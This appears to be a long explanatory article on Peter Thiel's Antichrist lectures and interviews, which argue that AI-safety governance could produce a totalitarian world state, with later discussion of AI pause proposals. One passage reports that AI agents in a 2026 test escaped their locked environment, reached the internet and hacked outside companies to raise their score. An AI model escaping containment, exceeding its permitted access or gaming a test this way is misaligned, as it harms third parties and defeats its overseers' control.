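# Peter Thiel's Antichrist scenario: AI-safety governance as a path to a totalitarian world state

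## What is Thiel's Antichrist scenario, and how did he put it to Ross Douthat?

Peter Thiel is an American technology investor. He co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, whose customers include armies, police forces and spy agencies, and was the first outside investor in Facebook. His venture-capital firm, Founders Fund, invests in AI. He backed Donald Trump in 2016, when few others in Silicon Valley did, and helped launch the career of JD Vance, now the vice president. He is also an unorthodox Christian and has been giving talks about the Antichrist since about 2023.

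Thiel claims that people who are frightened enough of catastrophe, including catastrophe from AI, will accept a world government that ends both freedom and technological progress. He identifies that government with the Antichrist of Christian prophecy. His claim is partly theology and partly a political forecast.

### The vocabulary

In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is a deceiver who takes Christ's place and rules the world before the end. The figure draws on several biblical passages, including Paul's warning in 2 Thessalonians of an enemy who claims to be God and Revelation's account of a beast that all the world worships. Thiel told Peter Robinson in a Hoover Institution interview (2024) that one can take such texts seriously without taking them completely literally. In the Hoover Institution's *Part II* (2024), he allowed that the Antichrist might be a type (Nero, maybe Napoleon),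 a system such as communism, or a single final dictator. All of these versions involve a one-world state, a government over the whole planet that no one can leave and no rival can check. Thiel compared it to East Germany with no escape.

Armageddon is the final battle in Revelation. Thiel uses the word for civilisation destroying itself through nuclear war, bioweapons, AI or the like. Secular writers call much the same possibilities existential risks, meaning dangers that could kill all humans or permanently ruin humanity's future. Thiel agrees that these dangers are real, but he complains that the usual list leaves out the totalitarian world state, which he ranks with the worst of them because nobody could reverse it.

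Paul writes that the Antichrist has not yet come because a restrainer, in Greek the *katechon*, holds him back, but he never explains who or what the restrainer is. Thiel has suggested the better side of the Roman Empire and, for the years 1949 to 1989, anti-communism. Thiel puts only limited weight on the idea, and theologians dispute his use of it.

Thiel's stagnation thesis predates his Antichrist talks. He holds that progress outside computing has slowed sharply since about 1970, and points to millennials who are no better off than their parents were at the same age. He also tells the Hoover Institution audience that there are perhaps a hundred times as many PhDs as in 1924, so even if science advances as fast as it did then, the average PhD achieves a hundredth as much. That drop would reflect badly on today's scientists only if discoveries were still as easy to make. Thiel mentions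 the economist Tyler Cowen's view that they are not, but suspects it is a baby boomer's excuse. He blames the slowdown partly on regulation and bad schools, but mainly on fear. After the atom bomb, science began to look like a trap that humanity was building for itself, and going slowly seemed better than racing towards Armageddon.

That explanation matters because it makes the last fifty years a small-scale trial of the Antichrist's method. Heer (2025), in *The Billionaires Are Abandoning Humanity*, a hostile column in *The Nation*, accepts that progress slowed but rejects Thiel's account of why. Left-wing historians such as Eric Hobsbawm and Robert Brenner have described the same long downturn through political economy. Thiel dates the end of progress to the summer of 1969, when the moon landing gave way to Woodstock and "the hippies won". Heer replies that Richard Nixon won, followed by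 Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher, who deregulated and cut taxes much as Thiel would wish, and the stagnation continued. If Heer is right, there is much less evidence that fear can govern a civilisation.

### From Carl Schmitt to "peace and safety"

Thiel was already writing about the Antichrist nearly two decades ago, in *The Straussian Moment* (Thiel, 2007), an essay on what the attacks of 11 September 2001 had revealed about the West. He argued that Europeans stopped fighting over ultimate questions after the religious wars of the seventeenth century and turned to commerce, which left their descendants baffled by enemies who still cared more about such questions than about money or life.

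Thiel drew on Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who was for a time a committed Nazi, for his idea of the Antichrist. Schmitt thought that politics consists in telling friends from enemies, so a state including all humanity is a contradiction because it would have no enemy. He feared that the world would instead give up politics for comfort and entertainment. He thought only the Antichrist could bring about this counterfeit unity, by seducing people with the promise of "peace and security". Thiel now quotes the biblical source, 1 Thessalonians 5:3, as "peace and safety", and calls it the Antichrist's slogan.

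Thiel took his idea of Armageddon from René Girard, the French literary theorist who taught at Stanford and became his friend. Girard held that people copy one another's desires and so become rivals. Early societies stopped the resulting violence by uniting against a scapegoat, whom they killed and later turned into a god. This works only while everyone believes the victim is guilty, and Girard thought the Bible exposed the victim's innocence. Modern people have therefore lost this way of containing violence, and since 1945 they have had nuclear weapons. On this reading, the apocalyptic prophecies forecast what humans will do to each other, without God needing to intervene.

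The essay ends by advising a Christian statesman to side with peace in every close case, which may surprise a listener to Thiel's later talks. It also quotes a passage from Schmitt in which the Antichrist is a magician who subdues nature and gives people ease, and no one fears technology. By 2024, Thiel was instead describing the Antichrist as someone who takes power by promising to stop technology.

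Thiel presented the new version as fixing a plot hole in earlier Antichrist stories. In Vladimir Solovyov's tale of the Antichrist (1900), and in Robert Hugh Benson's novel *Lord of the World* a few years later, a charismatic man takes over the earth, but neither book quite explains how. He makes hypnotic speeches and everybody submits. In Conversations with Tyler's *Political Theology* (2024), a public talk with Tyler Cowen in Miami, Thiel said that a novelist writing after 1945 would find the plot straightforward, because the Antichrist would talk constantly about Armageddon.

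Cowen thought disorder was a much greater risk. He found it hard to imagine China taking over India, or any single power ruling much of the Middle East. Thiel answered that he too would have expected chaos after 2001, but what followed was the Patriot Act, close tracking of money flows and the near-disappearance of the secret Swiss bank account. Those examples are decent evidence that states have increased their control over their own citizens, but not that states are merging, which was Cowen's point. Cowen then asked what to measure to find out whether the West was muddling through. Thiel declined to answer, calling the matter "somewhat analytic" and not really empirical, so it is unclear what observation would change his mind.

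Later that year he gave Hoover Institution viewers a reason to worry more about the Antichrist than about Armageddon. People can discuss nuclear war in polite company, he argued, but they get strange looks if they bring up the Antichrist, so the danger of a world state is more neglected and deserves the extra attention. That is a sensible way to decide what to worry about next, but it doesn't show that the danger is likely, since people also neglect dangers because they are remote.

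### The argument as Douthat heard it

By the autumn of 2025, when he was lecturing in San Francisco, Thiel had spent two full years presenting these ideas in public, according to Reader Supported News' *The Real Stakes, and Real Story, of Peter Thiel's Antichrist Obsession*. The appearance that drew the most comment was his podcast interview with Ross Douthat, a conservative Catholic columnist at the *New York Times*, which the paper released on 26 June 2025. In Conversations with Tyler's *Ross Douthat on Why Religion Makes More Sense Than You Think* (2025), Douthat had already explained why he was less apocalyptic than Thiel. The notes for the Thiel episode, in The New York Times' *A Mind-Bending Conversation with Peter Thiel*, put the discussion of AI at about 28 minutes and the Antichrist at about 44.

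Thiel told Douthat, as he had told Robinson, that AI was roughly as big as the internet in the late 1990s. It could create some great companies and add perhaps a percentage point a year to growth for a decade or so, but it might not be enough to end the stagnation. He said this in mid-2025, and AI has advanced a lot since then. He wanted AI despite this modest estimate. When Douthat wondered whether AI might turn out intelligent but conformist, and so stagnate too, Thiel replied that AI was better than the alternative, "and the alternative is nothing at all," as quoted in Complex's *Peter Thiel Hesitates When Asked if the Human Race Should Survive*. *EA as Antichrist*, a summary of his views on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes as a separate step in his argument the claim that AI is the only promising technology for avoiding stagnation. On this view, a government that stopped AI would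 remove the only promising way out of stagnation.

The Antichrist argument starts from the premise that the risks are real. Lonsdale's sympathetic essay, *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, identifies the next step, which is that the "default political solution" to all of them is "one-world governance". For nuclear weapons, that means a United Nations with real power to enforce its decisions. For AI, Thiel told Douthat, it means "global compute governance", or controlling AI by tracking or limiting the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run it. Thiel's version goes further, to a world government that logs every keystroke so that no one can program a dangerous AI. He had told Cowen that he found this at least as scary as the AI, and credited the underlying proposal to an essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

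He then compared two slogans. *One World or None*, a short film that atomic scientists backed in 1946, presented a choice between putting the bomb under a world government and being destroyed by it. Thiel thinks "Antichrist or Armageddon" is the same choice in Christian language. He had already explained to the Hoover Institution the advantage he sees in the Christian wording. Nobody offered "one world or none" picks none, so the world state wins by default, but "Antichrist or Armageddon" makes both options plainly terrible, so the listener starts looking for a third. The religious wording is useful because it presents the world state as a danger too, though it does not supply the third option.

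The Nerd Reich's *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?* quotes Thiel as saying that the way for the Antichrist to take over the world is to "talk about Armageddon nonstop". He said he could imagine a Dr. Strangelove, the mad nuclear strategist of Stanley Kubrick's film, or someone like Edward Teller, the physicist behind the hydrogen bomb, taking over in the seventeenth century. But people today are too scared of such men to follow them, so he concluded that the Antichrist is "far more likely to be Greta Thunberg", the Swedish climate activist.

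Heer overstated that remark, writing that Thiel "refers to" Thunberg as the Antichrist and is not being metaphorical. In the sentence Heer quotes, Thiel compares two kinds of candidate and says which is likelier. d'Ancona was closer in *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist*, reporting that Thiel thinks she "might well be" the Antichrist. In Thiel's argument, Thunberg stands for a kind of politics in which people are asked to make sacrifices in the name of survival. But he did choose to name a living 22-year-old, and he had been using her as his example for more than a year.

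### Douthat's two objections

Douthat's first objection was that some frightening burst of progress would have to begin before people became convinced that AI was about to kill them. If they were convinced, he thought, they might well turn to someone who promised peace and regulation. He added that twentieth-century dictatorships had failed partly because they could not know what was going on everywhere, so a lasting world tyranny would need something like AI to run it, and stagnation alone would not produce one. He also pointed out that Thunberg, the likelier candidate for Antichrist in Thiel's account, was at that moment "on a boat in the Mediterranean, protesting Israel."

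Thiel answered that environmentalism is already powerful. He said it is the strongest picture of the future in Europe, ahead of Islamic law and Chinese-style communism. He conceded that he did not know whether it was strong enough to create a world state, but argued that technology had become frightening after Los Alamos, where physicists built the first atom bomb, and that by the 1970s societies had stopped wanting more of it. This history shows, at most, that fear can slow technology down. People had a very concrete fear of nuclear war, and a film even demanded world government in response, but none followed. Thiel's low estimate of AI also weakens his case, because a technology on the scale of the late-1990s internet seems unlikely to frighten the whole planet into submission.

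Douthat's second objection concerned Thiel's own investments in AI and in Palantir, which builds tools for surveillance and war. He asked whether the Antichrist wouldn't use exactly those tools, and imagined a tyrant who forbids all further progress but is very pleased with what Palantir has done so far. Know Your Meme's *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist Ross Douthat Interview* reports that the exchange went viral because of Thiel's slow, stammering response, which is probably the main thing most viewers remember about it.

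Thiel said that he obviously did not think this was what he was doing, and Douthat said he did not think so either. Douthat asked again how the world would become willing to submit to permanent authoritarian rule. Thiel replied that it has in a sense been submitting for fifty years, to "peace and safety". He said that other countries defer to the US Food and Drug Administration on medicines and to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on reactors, so nobody can design a small reactor and build it in Argentina.

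This is a fair answer to the restated question of why people might obey, but Douthat had originally asked who would own the instruments. A state that logs every keystroke needs software to collect and search the logs, so it would be strange to fear the state and have no view on the software. The regulatory examples are also weaker than they sound, because Argentina defers to American regulators only while it finds that cheap and reassuring, and it could stop.

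Thiel could have defended Palantir better by saying that surveillance tools in the hands of rival nation states help to keep any one power from swallowing the rest, which would make the company part of the katechon. But he had said on Conversations with Tyler that the katechon always risks becoming the Antichrist, and that anti-communism had moved some way towards this after 1989. He had also thought about global order through surveillance well before Douthat raised it. In his early essay *The Straussian Moment*, while explaining the path that the philosopher Leo Strauss seemed to open, Thiel proposed Echelon, the secret cooperation of the world's intelligence services, as the decisive route to "a truly global pax Americana". Later in the essay, he doubts that path for reasons drawn from Girard.

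### The hesitation

The clip that spread furthest comes from the segment on AI and human evolution, which starts about eight minutes before the Antichrist comes up. Douthat said that a number of people in AI see it as a route to transhumanism, the use of technology to transcend the human body, perhaps by creating a successor species or merging mind and machine. He asked whether this was fantasy, hype, delusion or something Thiel worried about. Thiel said, "Um, yeah." Douthat then suggested that Thiel would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel said "Uh", then that he didn't know, then "I would" twice, while Douthat remarked on the long hesitation. Thiel said there were many questions implicit in this. When Douthat asked outright whether the human race should survive, Thiel said "Yes", then added that he would also like us to solve these problems radically.

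Thiel then explained what he meant by "radically". He described the transhumanist ideal as turning the natural body into an immortal one. He brought up transvestites and transsexuals and complained that such changes are far too small: "we want more transformation than that". He said people should be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies, and suggested that Christianity promises something similar. *Transumanism is a Christian Heresy (and a False Gospel)*, a Christian commentary by Stonestreet and Morris, reports Douthat's reply that in Christianity God does the transforming, and that a person who attempts it alone "with a bunch of machines" is likely to end up a character in a dystopia.

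Know Your Meme's *What's With All The Memes About Peter Thiel Being the 'Antichrist'?* counted more than 180,000 YouTube views of the episode in its first four days. Much of the coverage reduced the pause to Thiel being unsure whether humanity should exist. The *Complex* headline says he hesitated over whether the human race "should survive", although the long hesitation came before Douthat phrased the question that way. The article gives the sequence correctly. Comment's *Awake O Sleeper*, a 2026 editorial in a Christian magazine, called it "the pause heard round the world" and marked another short pause before the "Yes". The editorial's transcript stops at Thiel's next word, "But", omitting what he wanted to add.

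Critics drew large conclusions from this exchange. Techdirt's *Ideas Without Love* describes Thiel as weighing the intellectual merits of human extinction, but it infers his thoughts from a silence. Torres (2025) makes a more careful case in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, which quotes both the preceding question and the "Yes". Torres argues that anyone who wants to replace *Homo sapiens* with radically altered successors favours the extinction of our species, whatever they call it. But Torres also reports that Thiel rejected uploading his mind to a computer, saying "I'd rather have my body." People can reasonably disagree about whether someone whose body no longer ages is still human. That may have been one of the questions Thiel found implicit in Douthat's, though he never listed them.

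When Douthat asked him directly, Thiel said he wanted humanity to survive, so the exchange is poor evidence that he wants it to end. It is better evidence of how conditional his attachment is to human beings as they are now, and the sentences after his "Yes" are enough to support that reading.

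## What did Thiel say in the San Francisco lectures, and how has the argument changed since?

After the Douthat interview, Thiel gave four lectures on the Antichrist at the Commonwealth Club, a public-affairs forum in San Francisco, on Mondays from 15 September to 6 October 2025. A nonprofit called ACTS 17 Collective, short for Acknowledging Christ in Technology and Society, hosted them. According to its listing, *The Antichrist*, each evening had an hour's lecture, half an hour of questions from Peter Robinson and half an hour from the audience. The organisers sold tickets only for the full series because each lecture built on the last.

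The organizers also declared the series off the record. Giatti (2025), in *ACTS 17 Collective pulls attendee's ticket for Peter Thiel's 'Antichrist' lecture series*, reported that ACTS 17 revoked one attendee's ticket after that person published notes on the first lecture. On 10 October, four days after the final lecture, The Washington Post's *What billionaire Peter Thiel said in his private ‘Antichrist lectures’* (2025) described recordings its reporters had reviewed, and other outlets soon had them too. Thiel doesn't seem to have minded much. Clarke (2025), in *Tech billionaire Thiel claims regulators are the 'antichrist'*, quotes him telling the audience that secrecy was "a pretty good marketing shtick".

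### On the recordings

The libertarian magazine *Reason* also acquired the recordings, and its article *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* identifies which lecture many of the quotations come from. In the first, Thiel introduced himself as a "small-o orthodox Christian" and a "humble classical liberal" whose only departure from classical liberalism was his fear of the Antichrist. He said the Antichrist of the 21st century "is a Luddite who wants to stop all science". According to *Leaked Recordings Show Peter Thiel Cast AI Critics and Greta Thunberg*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, he described the figure as "someone like Greta or Eliezer".

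Eliezer is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a Bay Area writer who warns about AI and wants governments to restrain it. By grouping him with Thunberg, Thiel cast AI safety, the effort to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, as a political enemy. Previously, it had mostly served in his argument as an example of something frightening.

In the remark from the second lecture that made headlines, Thiel named Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Thunberg among the "legionnaires of the Antichrist", people who "argue for world government to stop science", as quoted by *Reason*. Other outlets reported a broader claim. The Washington Post had him applying the phrase to Thunberg and to critics of technology or AI, Clarke's headline described regulators as the Antichrist himself, and the notes to a podcast episode, Post Reports (2025), have him asserting that people who favour regulation are against God. The words *Reason*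 quotes are narrower than any of these. They refer to servants of the Antichrist who argue for world government, which a senator who wants safety tests for AI models is not doing. Thiel is partly to blame for the confusion, since his phrase "someone like Greta or Eliezer" presents Thunberg and Yudkowsky as the kind of person who could be the Antichrist.

In the same lecture, Thiel said the Antichrist would use a reformed Leviathan "to take over the world". Leviathan was the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for a government strong enough to frighten people into keeping the peace. On this account, the institutions of a world state would exist before the Antichrist took control of them, so one can look for them now.

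In the third lecture, Thiel argued that an "Antichrist-like system" of international governance already exists, made up of "tax treaties, financial surveillance, and sanctions architecture". He had already cited the Patriot Act to Cowen, and he now added the US Treasury and SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments. He complained that an American citizen cannot escape taxation anywhere on earth, and he tied this to Revelation 13, where nobody can buy or sell without the mark of the beast.

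The financial argument is more concrete than anything Thiel had told Douthat. The tax and sanctions powers it relies on are real, but they are less convincing as evidence of a world state. The United States taxes its citizens abroad under its own laws, and most other countries don't do the same. Governments use sanctions against rivals, so a sanctions system implies that rivals still exist. The system Thiel describes looks more like one very powerful country acting far beyond its borders.

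Thiel called the American empire the natural candidate for both the katechon, or restrainer, and the Antichrist. He described it as "ground zero of the one-world state" and also of the resistance to it. It is hard to tell which role America is playing at a given moment. Thiel admired Cold War anti-communism because "you could do some pretty bad stuff because the communists were so much worse", and he praised the CIA of those decades for acting as a rogue agency. That praise seems at odds with the lectures' concern about unaccountable power. *Reason* found the lectures surprisingly libertarian overall but counted these remarks among the exceptions.

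According to Particle.news, Thiel also thought Bill Gates and Xi Jinping were unlikely candidates for the Antichrist. That would fit his theory, in which the Antichrist has to be someone frightened people all over the world would want to follow. Neither a software billionaire nor the head of the Chinese Communist Party is an obvious choice.

Thiel also mentioned Pope Leo XIV, in connection with his fear of what he calls a "caesaropapist" world state, in which one authority holds both political and religious power. He said JD Vance, a Catholic, was "too close to the Pope", and that he hoped for many more conflicts between them. *JD Vance’s Top Donor Suggests Pope Leo XIV is Tool of Antichrist*, an essay in Letters from Leo, a newsletter devoted to the pope, reads much more into these remarks. In the sentences *Reason* quotes, Thiel fears a fusion of church and state that has not happened,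 and he does not describe Leo as anyone's tool.

Thiel gave listeners little advice on how to resist the Antichrist. He declined to offer a "systematic formula", told them to think for themselves and, in the final lecture, said it was up to them to make choices. Bradley Onishi, who had studied Thiel's earlier talks for a book, told Gazetteer SF that he found "not much new" in the published notes. That is fair for the theology, but Yudkowsky's more prominent role and the detailed complaint about banking give the argument a more definite political target than it had in Thiel's interview with Douthat.

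### "Neither"

In November 2025 Thiel and Sam Wolfe published a companion essay, *Voyages to the End of the World*, in *First Things*, a conservative religious journal. They interpret four works of fiction as a four-century debate about whether science will bring on the Antichrist or hold him off.

The first text is Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis* (1626), in which sailors blown off course after leaving Peru reach the island of Bensalem, where a secretive college of scientists has mastered medicine, weather and war. Thiel and Wolfe translate the island's name as "son of peace" or "son of safety" and take it as an allusion to the Antichrist's slogan. They identify Joabin, a learned islander who explains the local customs, as the Antichrist and Bensalem's hidden ruler. They also suppose that the unfinished story was heading for the conquest of the world, though Bacon wrote no such ending. Their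 reading rests on parallels with biblical verses and on the assumption that Bacon was hiding his meaning, which means that even what he left unsaid can count as evidence.

Jonathan Swift answers him in *Gulliver's Travels*. On the flying island of Laputa, scientists live in terror of comets while their king punishes late taxpayers below by blocking out the sun. In the academy on the ground, researchers try to extract sunbeams from cucumbers as the country starves. In this reading, Swift thinks the new science is either wicked or useless. Thiel and Wolfe think the charge of uselessness was proved wrong, since Edison did produce artificial light and the nineteenth century brought vaccines and railways. Science also produced the machine gun, dynamite and eventually the atom bomb, after which people began to look for ways to stop it.

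The essay cites some real history here. Wendell Willkie, a former Republican presidential candidate, had a huge bestseller in 1943 with *One World*, a plea for world government. J. Robert Oppenheimer agreed that there could be no lasting peace without one, and John F. Kennedy spoke in 1963 of an international system strong enough to settle disputes and let nations disarm. Serious people wanted something like the world state Thiel fears because they were frightened, but they didn't get it even in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

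Alan Moore's comic *Watchmen* (1986–87) supplies the plot that Thiel thinks earlier Antichrist stories lacked. Adrian Veidt, a billionaire industrialist, fakes an alien attack that kills millions in New York, and the terrified Americans and Soviets set up a world government. Veidt gets power by making people afraid of the future, whereas Bacon's Antichrist offered them the benefits of science.

The last work is Eiichiro Oda's *One Piece*, a Japanese comic about pirates that has run for 28 years and sold more than 570 million copies. Its World Government has ruled for eight centuries under a secret sovereign, Imu. The essay matches Imu to the Antichrist and the pirate hero, Luffy, to Christ. Thiel and Wolfe prefer *One Piece* to Moore's *Watchmen* because it is set long after the bargain, when readers can see the harm the world state has done, including its suppression of old technology. *Watchmen*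 takes place just before the catastrophe, when a world state looks like the lesser evil.

That is a good reply to anyone who considers only the danger that a world government would remove. But the two modern villains don't fit well with the Luddite Thiel described in the lectures. Veidt is a technologist whose company's logo is all over the rebuilt city, and Imu keeps a weapon like a nuclear bomb while forbidding other people's research. Both resemble the tyrant in Douthat's question about Palantir.

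The essay ends with the choice between "Antichrist or Armageddon". Thiel and Wolfe write that the Christian replies "Neither" and prays for "new miracles, new technologies, and strange new possibilities". They reject both Imu's government and a sea full of lawless pirates, and say that Oda must reveal "a narrow, third way" between them in his comic. They have faith that he will, but they don't describe the third way in any detail. They do make clear that research should go on. The scientist who built Imu's weapon still believes that science can save people, and they side with him. They don't say who, other than a world government, should stop the next such weapon.

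### Paris, Rome and two popes

Wherever he went in 2026, Thiel repeated his core argument that fear will bring about a one-world state that stops technology, though his choice of whom to attack changed more than the argument did.

Thiel's January talk in Paris added little that was new. Lichtenberg (2026) reports that in a series of talks, the latest of them behind closed doors in Paris, he tied the Antichrist to the "end of modernity" and kept Thunberg as a central example. In March he gave four invitation-only lectures in Rome on consecutive days, according to Associated Press' *Peter Thiel brings his lectures on the Antichrist to the Vatican's doorstep* (2026). The Advocate reported that they took place in the Palazzo Orsini Taverna, near Vatican City, with no media or recording devices. The visit caused a row in the Church, and Thiel wrote afterwards that he had expected the Church to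 ignore him.

In a second *First Things* essay, "The Pope and the Antichrist", Thiel summarizes what he told his audience in Rome. Il Foglio's *Thiel, the Pope and the Antichrist* (2026) published long extracts from the essay in July. Thiel had urged the audience to listen to Pope Benedict XVI, even when Benedict spoke quietly, because Benedict believed he was living at the end of time.

Some of the evidence is solid. Benedict, born Joseph Ratzinger, brought up the Antichrist in a New York lecture in 1988 and had a cardinal preach to the Vatican leadership about Solovyov's tale in 2007. He became blunter after he resigned. He wrote to a Slovak politician that the Antichrist's power was spreading, and told an interviewer that modern society punishes opponents of its anti-Christian creed with social exclusion. Thiel regrets that Benedict waited so long. He argues that a Christian who thinks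 time is short ought to speak openly, even if a philosopher can hide his meaning for readers in later centuries to find.

Thiel then tries to identify the person Benedict had in mind. He considers Benedict's successor, Francis, but decides on Hans Küng, a liberal theologian who had been Benedict's colleague at Tübingen in the 1960s. Solovyov's Antichrist has an honorary doctorate in theology from Tübingen, a detail Benedict enjoyed repeating. Küng also campaigned for a "world ethos" shared by all religions, arguing that nations cannot have peace until religions do, and Thiel connects this to "peace and safety". But Benedict's joke about a university where he had taught is weak evidence for such an accusation. In 2024, Thiel had used Solovyov's story to complain that nobody explained how the Antichrist takes over. By 2026, he was using it as a clue to what the Antichrist would be like, an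 educated humanitarian with a plan for world peace.

Fortune (2026) described the resulting figure as a kindly administrator who talks of safety and ethics and builds regulatory regimes across borders, and remarked that he looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Peter Thiel. That is a fair reason to question Thiel's motive, though an argument can be both self-serving and right. A more direct problem is that Benedict worried about unbelief and pressure on Christians who dissent. None of the statements Thiel collects from him concerns technology going too slowly, so Benedict's authority doesn't support the part of the argument about AI.

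Leo XIV, the living pope, is much easier to connect with AI, because in May 2026 he published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal teaching letter) on protecting the human person in the age of AI. Thiel had already called him a "woke American pope" at a lecture before the Rome visit, according to The Daily Beast's *Trumpy Billionaire Challenges Pope With Secret Antichrist Meetings Near Vatican*. He later called Leo a "useful idiot for the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party, in a podcast interview recorded in Berlin, according to *PETER THIEL WARNS THAT A FUTURE DEMOCRATIC PRESIDENT* in the partisan newsletter Uniting Now (2026). He reasoned that Beijing would ignore the pope's appeals for restraint while American lawmakers might heed them, so only America would slow down.

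This familiar argument about national competition is in tension with the Antichrist argument. If China will never accept limits on AI, such limits are unlikely to lead to a world government. Thiel could say that a weakened America would leave China free to build the world state itself, but then the danger would come from Beijing, and the Antichrist would no longer need to be a Luddite.

### Nashville

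The next series took place in Nashville on four Mondays from 28 September to 19 October 2026. The Pamphleteer, a local news site, ran it with a group called Meriwether Academy in the Freemasons' Grand Lodge of Tennessee. Its listing, *The Nashville Antichrist Lectures*, offered all four nights for $100, off the record and without devices. Jill Smiley (2026), who wrote about attending for Baptist News Global, recalls guards confiscating notebooks, pens and Bibles on the first night. The *Nashville Scene* still had several full recordings and transcripts less than an hour after that lecture ended, according to Motycka's *Peter Thiel Draws Hundreds Downtown for 'Antichrist' Lectures*.

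*Politico* obtained recordings of the first two lectures and reported on them on 8 October. *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) repeats the main quotations. Thiel said that Barack Obama and the pope knew AI was unpopular and wanted to exploit that. He said Obama's party had no ideas but could at least oppose AI, and that Leo needed a popular cause to distract people from the Church's child abuse scandals. He also said that effective altruism had "brainwashed a significant portion of the people working on AI". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning, and it was an early funder of AI safety.

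Thiel offered no evidence for these motives in the passages Tuddenham quotes. If AI is that unpopular, though, his theory becomes somewhat more plausible. Douthat had doubted that people would become frightened enough of AI to hand over power, and a public that rewards politicians for opposing AI is at least closer to that level of fear. But a party that campaigns against AI to win an American election is taking part in ordinary national politics, and voters can remove its leaders at the next election.

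The charge of brainwashing may be meant to address a newer problem for Thiel's argument. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him. These men are building the technology, so they are hard to dismiss as Luddites who want to stop all science. If an ideology has captured the engineers, Thiel can still treat calls for a slowdown as opposition to science, even when they come from people building AI.

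Of everything Thiel added in San Francisco, his argument that the Antichrist would take away financial freedom has lasted best. *Peter Thiel is a ROME Guy, No Surprise* (VisuNews, 2026), a hostile account by an attendee, describes the third lecture. Thiel repeated his stagnation thesis and blamed people like Yudkowsky for holding back AI and new financial instruments. He then held out a fistful of cash, asked who wanted it and gave it to a taker, to show that everybody values being able to hand money to anyone for any reason. He said the Antichrist would take that freedom away. The Christian Post's *4 highlights from Peter Thiel’s leaked ‘Antichrist’ lectures* (2026) reports the same prediction, that the Antichrist will "abolish financial freedom", from recordings that *The Verge* had obtained months earlier.

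In the last lecture he turned back to the Church. *The Global Capital of Protestantism* (Hale, 2026), which draws on a tape of the evening, reports that Thiel called the Catholic Church a dubious ally. Uniting Now also reports that he predicted the Vatican would not stand up to a future Democratic president who used the regulation of technology to impose a one-world state, that he equated this president with the Antichrist, and that he described the United States as the final form of the Roman Empire. The newsletter does not quote him directly on the president, so this is the least secure of the Nashville reports. If it is accurate, Thiel's complaint about the papacy had nearly reversed in the year since San Francisco, where he feared a pope with too much influence over an American leader.

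Motycka, in *Thiel’s 'Antichrist' Never Turns Up*, counted about six hours of lectures and complained that Thiel never delivered the Antichrist he had promised. But Thiel ended with instructions, which he had refused to give in San Francisco. He said that Nashville was "arguably the global capital of Protestantism" and that his audience should not leave finance, technology and politics to people in other cities. He told them to "get over your inferiority complex and fight".

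## Would governing AI risk lead to a totalitarian world state?

Thiel's forecast doesn't need the theology. In secular terms it is an argument with five premises:

1. Fear of AI makes people demand control over it.
2. Control works only if it covers the whole world.
3. Worldwide control requires surveillance of nearly everyone.
4. A government with that much power becomes permanent and ends progress.
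5. Life under such a government is at least as bad as the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

Someone who accepts all five should oppose any AI governance strong enough to work. Thiel spends most of his time on fear and much less on whether control has to be worldwide, intrusive and permanent.

### Fear and the demand for control

The events of 2026 support Thiel's claim about fear better than anything he could cite to Douthat. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the breach rattled even Sam Altman, who later said that the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt. A week after the disclosure, employees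 of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatures.

A *Reason* article compares Thiel's warning to *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), in which the economic historian Robert Higgs connected the growth of government to crises. This gives this part of Thiel's argument a secular precedent, which readers who give no weight to Revelation can still take seriously.

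But people can want control without getting it. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's latest proposals were poorly received outside his own company. Thiel's scenario requires a fear strong enough to make governments hand their power to another government, and so far a serious scare has produced only a letter and some proposed legislation.

The same events suggest that Thiel's estimate in 2025, that AI was about as big as the late-1990s internet, was too low. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer of 2025. The open letter, reproduced by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, states that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. More powerful AI is more likely to frighten the public, but it also makes that fear more justified.

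### National rules and worldwide ones

The people Thiel groups together disagree about whether control has to be global. Amodei, for example, wants national law, which Congress could later repeal and other countries would not have to obey. In June 2026 he proposed modelling AI rules on the Federal Aviation Administration, the US agency that certifies aircraft. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with principles for legislation, including outside testing and a government power to block risky training. Amodei also wants a legal waiting period before a company can use a new frontier model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives the proposed wait as 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has imposed a 14-day wait on itself and put off training its next model by at least six weeks.

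The "Pacing the Frontier" letter goes a little further. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools for use if a slowdown becomes necessary. The signatories leave open who would use them.

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, calls for worldwide enforcement. It appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which builds on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task,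 with anything like today's methods would cause human extinction. The treaty would ban superintelligence everywhere. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a deal between America and China alone would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up.

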